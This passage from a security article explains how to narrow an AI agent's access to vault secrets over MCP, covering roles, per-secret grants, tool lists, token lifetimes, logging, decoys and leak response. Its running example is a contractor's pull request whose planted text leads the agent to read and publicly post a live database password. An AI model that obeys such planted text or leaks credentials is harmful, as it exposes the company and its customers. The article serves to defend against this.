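An agent that reports which secrets expire next month needs only names and dates. All three vaults can grant access to these without granting access to the values:

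| Power | Azure Key Vault role | AWS Secrets Manager permission | HashiCorp Vault permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| See names and properties | Key Vault Reader | ListSecrets, DescribeSecret | "list" and "read" on metadata paths |
| Read values | Key Vault Secrets User | GetSecretValue | "read" on data paths |
| Change secrets | Key Vault Secrets Officer | PutSecretValue, DeleteSecret | "create", "update" and "delete" on data paths |

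(The HashiCorp column describes version 2 of its key-value store, which keeps metadata and data on separate paths.)

Role and permission names are easy to misread. Azure's Key Vault Reader role doesn't let an agent read a secret's contents, but HashiCorp Vault's "read" permission on a data path does.

Some roles that can't read secrets still let their holders gain that access. Microsoft says the Key Vault Contributor role allows managing vaults without access to their contents, but warns that in a vault using the older access policies, people with contributor permissions can grant themselves that access. Role-based access prevents this because contributors can't switch the vault back to access policies. An agent shouldn't have the Key Vault Data Access Administrator role either, because its holder can assign the Secrets User role, presumably including to itself.

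Azure also adds an identity's roles together. If the agent's identity inherits the Secrets User role from the whole subscription, giving it the Reader role on one vault does not remove that access. AWS and HashiCorp Vault let an administrator explicitly deny access, which overrides other grants.

The retailer's agent can't work with a metadata role alone, because its tests need two values.

### Separate vaults or single secrets

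Suppose 30 of the retailer's secrets are for live systems and 10 are for testing, and 4 of the test secrets belong to the website. If the retailer moves the test secrets to their own vault and gives the agent a role there, the agent can read 10 secrets, 8 more than it needs. With one vault for each application in each environment, as Microsoft recommends, the agent can read the website's 4 test secrets, 2 more than it needs.

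Granting the agent access to only the two secrets removes its excess access. Microsoft generally discourages granting access to individual secrets but makes an exception for secrets that several applications share. The exception arguably applies here, since the agent uses the same test secrets as the website. The alternative is to copy the two secrets into a vault for the agent, but then someone has to update both copies whenever a secret changes.

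If the agent has access only to individual secrets, it can't list the vault's contents, so its configuration has to include the names of the two secrets. This also makes the contractor's attack harder, because his text can no longer get the agent to fetch a list of names to choose from.

In AWS and HashiCorp Vault, administrators often write policies that name individual secrets or paths, so narrow grants are more common there. A wildcard in the policy can widen the grant by matching secrets the company adds later.

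### Choosing which tools to load

By default, the Azure MCP Server groups its tools into one per service. Another mode exposes more than 200 tools separately. Microsoft suggests loading only the tools a task needs, mainly to improve performance and stay within limits such as Visual Studio Code's 128 tools per request. This also helps security, because a session that reviews code can run without the Key Vault tools. It can also run without the Azure tools that send email or write to storage, which removes some of the ways a secret could leak.

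A short list of tools limits the model but not the identity, so a stolen token still opens all 40 secrets.

The July revision of MCP makes it easier to enforce such a list outside the server. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), HTTP requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the rest of the request. The header doesn't include the tool's inputs, however. Since the same tool reads both the test password and the live connection string, a gateway that checks only the header can't allow one and refuse the other. In Azure's default mode, it probably couldn't distinguish listing secrets from reading them either.

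A tool list can also go out of date. The US National Security Agency warns in its information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that a server's capabilities can change after a user has approved it, often without a new approval. Microsoft's sample configurations start the latest version of the Azure server, so the tools may change from one day to the next. Pinning the version prevents unexpected changes, but then someone has to install security updates by hand.

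### Keeping strangers' text away from secrets

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "context over-sharing" in its list of ten MCP risks, which is still in beta. This happens when an agent's working memory exposes information from one task to another task or user. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle and keeping the sensitive ones separate. For work with secrets, Microsoft recommends discarding the agent's context afterwards and making stored session data expire quickly.

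The retailer could use one session to review pull requests and another to test them. Only the testing session's identity would have access to the two secrets. The sessions must not share a conversation history, saved memory or sign-in, because any of these could carry a secret or a planted instruction from one to the other.

This protects the secrets from the contractor's description but not from his code. When the retailer tests his change, the website runs with the test database's password, and his code can print that password or send it elsewhere. The test results may also contain text he wrote, which would again expose a model that reads them to a stranger's instructions. An ordinary script can run the tests instead of a model, on a machine that can connect only to the test database and the payment provider's test system.

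Even a very narrow grant therefore leaves some risk to the two secrets. The retailer can limit the harm from a leak by filling the test database with invented customers and making sure the payment key can't move real money.

### Time limits on tokens, grants and secrets

A company can also limit how long access lasts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to reduce the harm from a leaked one. The benefit is modest for a vault because any secrets a thief has copied keep working after the token expires.

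A temporary grant limits when an identity has a role. Spectral's *Enable Role Based Access Control for Azure Key Vault* notes that Azure's role-based model works with privileged identity management, which gives people access only when they need it. The senior developer could request access to live secrets for a few hours whenever she had to repair something. Even if her agent still used her sign-in, the contractor's text could expose only the test secrets on a day without repairs.

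A program can't go through the steps of requesting a role, so an administrator would give the agent's identity a grant with an end date, or open and close its access automatically around each test. With the second method, ten six-minute tests a day would leave access open for one hour in 24. That limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token when no test is running. It does little against planted text, which the agent reads during the session, while its access is open.

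The secret itself can expire too. HashiCorp Vault can create a new database user when a program requests one and delete that user after a set time. Each test then gets its own password, and the database's log shows which test's password someone used. However, HashiCorp Vault needs a database account that can create users, which is more powerful than any of the users it creates. A test that runs longer than expected may also fail when HashiCorp Vault deletes its user.

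If a company changes a password every *T* days, a copy stolen at a random moment works for *T*/2 days on average, assuming nobody notices the theft. That is about six months for a password changed every year and 45 days for one changed every 90 days. A password created for a single test might last an hour, but an attacker whose program watches for the agent's comment could still use it within seconds. A short lifetime therefore mainly stops the attacker from coming back later or selling the password.

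Microsoft recommends closing the vault to the public internet as well, so that a stolen token can't be used to open it from outside the company's network. This doesn't protect a secret that has already left the vault, so the database needs its own restrictions on who can connect.

### What MCP's authorization rules cover

When an agent connects to a remote vault server, a separate authorization server issues the token and the vault server checks it. Agentic AI Foundation compares the first to a passport office and the second to a bouncer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange as it stands since the July revision:

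1. The client sends a request without a token. The vault server refuses it and replies with directions to its authorization server. The reply should also list the scopes, or named permissions, that the request requires.
2. The client asks the authorization server for a token and names the vault server as the place where it will use the token.
3. The user signs in and approves the request.
4. The client includes the token in every later request. The vault server must check that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.
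5. The vault server uses a separate token to call the vault. It must not pass on the one it received from the client.

These rules limit what a thief can do with a token. If another server leaks the token it received from the developer's client, the vault server should refuse it because it names the wrong server. The ban on forwarding tokens predates the July revision, since it already appears in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025). The current edition explains that a forwarded token can bypass controls such as rate limits and can make the next service's log show the wrong source for a request.

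The July revision adds protection against a malicious authorization server. The client must check which server a sign-in response came from before using it, and must not reuse credentials from one server at another.

None of this changes the retailer's count. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules don't apply to a local server that exchanges messages with the host directly instead of over HTTP. Under the protocol, such a server should take its credentials from its environment, which on a laptop may mean the developer's open Azure session. Even with a remote server, the calls triggered by the contractor's text use a valid token issued for that server.

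Scopes could help if a vault server had one for listing secrets and another for reading them. The client would start with the listing scope, and the user would have to approve the reading scope when the agent first needed it. But under the protocol, clients are supposed to keep earlier scopes when they request new ones, so one approval can cover many later reads. If the server doesn't list the scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises.

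An NSA information sheet criticizes MCP for leaving token lifetimes to implementers. The sheet was published two months before the July revision of MCP, but that revision still recommends, rather than requires, short-lived access tokens.

The revision also removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model an identifier, called a handle, to send back later. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that an attacker can use planted text to obtain a handle, which then works as a credential. This works only if the server breaks the protocol's rule against accepting a handle as proof of identity. A vault server that broke this rule might, for example, accept one user's approval from a different caller.

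### The retailer's 38 excess secrets

The table shows what each arrangement does to the retailer's count, assuming that it normally changes its passwords and keys once a year:

| Arrangement | Reachable secrets | Excess | Longest time a stolen value works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the developer's sign-in | 40 | 38 | 1 year |
| Agent has its own identity with her role | 40 | 38 | 1 year |
| Same identity, with fewer tools loaded | 40 | 38 | 1 year |
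| Role on a vault for all test secrets | 10 | 8 | 1 year |
| Role on a vault for the website's test secrets | 4 | 2 | 1 year |
| Access to the two secrets only | 2 | 0 | 1 year |
| The same, with both changed every 90 days | 2 | 0 | 90 days |
| The same, with a new database password for each test | 2 | 0 | 1 hour for the database, 90 days for the payment key |
| Managed identity for the database and a credential broker for the payment key | 0 | 0 | No stored value to steal |

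The count doesn't reflect that some secrets matter more than others. Cutting the agent's access from 40 secrets to ten removes every live one, including the customer database's connection string, so it probably helps more than all the later steps combined. Going from four to two may not be worth much effort if the two removed open only test systems. In the last row, planted text can still make the agent misuse its connections to the database and the payment provider, but it can't expose their credentials.

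### Administrative costs and failed tasks

Narrow access takes work to set up and maintain. Switching an existing vault from access policies to roles cancels all its policies at once, and Microsoft warns of outages if an administrator hasn't assigned equivalent roles. If each grant covers a single secret, twelve agents that each use two secrets need 24 grants, and someone has to check that all of them are still necessary.

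Some tasks will fail because they need a secret the agent can't access. Suppose a pull request changes how the website sends email, and testing it requires the email provider's test key. The vault denies the agent's request, and the developer has to ask an administrator for a new grant, which can take several minutes to take effect after approval. If one review in 20 needs an extra secret and the agent does ten reviews a day, this happens every other day on average.

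People under this pressure tend to grant more than the task needs. OWASP's *MCP02:2025* calls the result scope creep, in which an agent's narrow permissions gradually become broad. In an invented example from Microsoft's *MCP02*, a team gives a read-only code checker write permission so that it can update documentation. A year later, the team drops the documentation feature but forgets to revoke the permission, and an attacker who steals a developer's credentials after that can use it.

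An end date on each extra grant prevents this kind of forgetting, but more tasks will fail when grants expire. The vault's log also helps, because it shows which secrets the agent has stopped reading. For the retailer, giving the agent all four of the website's test secrets may be the best compromise, since it should prevent many of the failures without exposing any live secrets.

### What the logs record

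An administrator can set Azure Key Vault to log each request with its time, the operation, the secret's address, the result, and the caller's identity and network address. The log can't include the prompt, because the vault receives only a token and a request. The conversation that led to the request stays with the host and the model provider.

If the agent uses the developer's sign-in, its reads and hers can look almost the same in the log. An investigator who finds a read of the live connection string under her name has to ask her whether she meant to do it. If the agent has its own identity, the same read is logged under that identity and is immediately suspicious.

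To find out why the agent read a secret, the company must also keep records in the host or the MCP server. The NSA says many MCP implementations log little or nothing. It recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result (a short fingerprint from which nobody should be able to recover the original). OWASP also recommends recording changes to the context in logs that nobody can alter.

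Following the NSA's advice literally would be a mistake for a vault server. The tool that creates a secret takes the value as an input, so a log of exact inputs would contain the secret, and OWASP lists secrets in protocol logs among its ten risks. Logging a plain hash instead isn't safe for a weak password, because an attacker can hash likely passwords until one matches. HashiCorp Vault's audit log uses hashes that depend on a hidden key, which prevents this guessing but still lets an administrator check whether a leaked value appears in the log.

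Investigators also need a way to match the two sets of records. Azure's log has a field for an identifier that the caller supplies. If a company's vault server put the host's task number in that field, an investigator could trace an entry in the vault's log to the conversation that led to it.

### Decoy secrets

A decoy is a secret that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to read it suggests an attack. The retailer could store one under a name like "customer-database-live" and set an alert on it. The value could be a credential that grants no access and triggers a second alert when someone tries it. The second alert would also show that the value had left the company.

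Reading the whole vault always triggers a decoy's alert, but an attacker who chooses a single secret may avoid the decoys. If the contractor's text tells the agent to pick at random from four names that look like live databases, and two of them are decoys, the chance of an alert is 50%. If he already knows the real name, the chance is zero. The alert may also come too late to stop the leak, since an agent can post a secret in a comment seconds after reading it.

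Once the agent's access is narrow, the retailer gets much of this benefit without decoys. The agent doesn't need any of the other 38 secrets, and Azure also logs the requests it refuses. A refused request for the live connection string is a strong warning, and the value stays in the vault. Some alarms will be false, because a model can request the wrong secret by mistake.

### What to revoke first after a leak

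Suppose the contractor's attack has worked and the connection string is in a public comment. The order of the response matters, because a password that the company replaces too early can leak the same way as the old one:

1. Stop the agent and any automatic jobs that could start it again. Otherwise the planted text may make it read the new password.
2. Remove the agent identity's access to the vault. Azure checks roles on every request, so this also stops a stolen token from reading more secrets, though the change can take several minutes. If the agent used the developer's sign-in, she loses access too.
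3. Use the vault's log to list every secret the identity read after the pull request arrived. Treat all of them as leaked, along with any that were already in the agent's context.
4. Change the leaked passwords in the systems that accept them, starting with the live database.
5. Store the new values in the vault and restart the programs that use them.
6. Search the database's own log for connections that used the old password.
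7. Delete the planted text, the comment and any saved conversations that contain it, and check the agent's settings and memory for a back door. Then give the agent a narrower role than before.

A common mistake is to update the password only in the vault. The vault just stores a copy, so the old password works until someone changes it in the database.

The website can't connect to the database between steps 4 and 5, so the shop may go offline. The retailer can avoid this by creating a second database account, moving the website to it and then deleting the first, but the contractor can use the old password until the move is finished. When the live connection string is in a public comment, a few minutes of downtime is less harmful than leaving the password working for longer. The retailer can use the slower method for a test password that opens only invented data.
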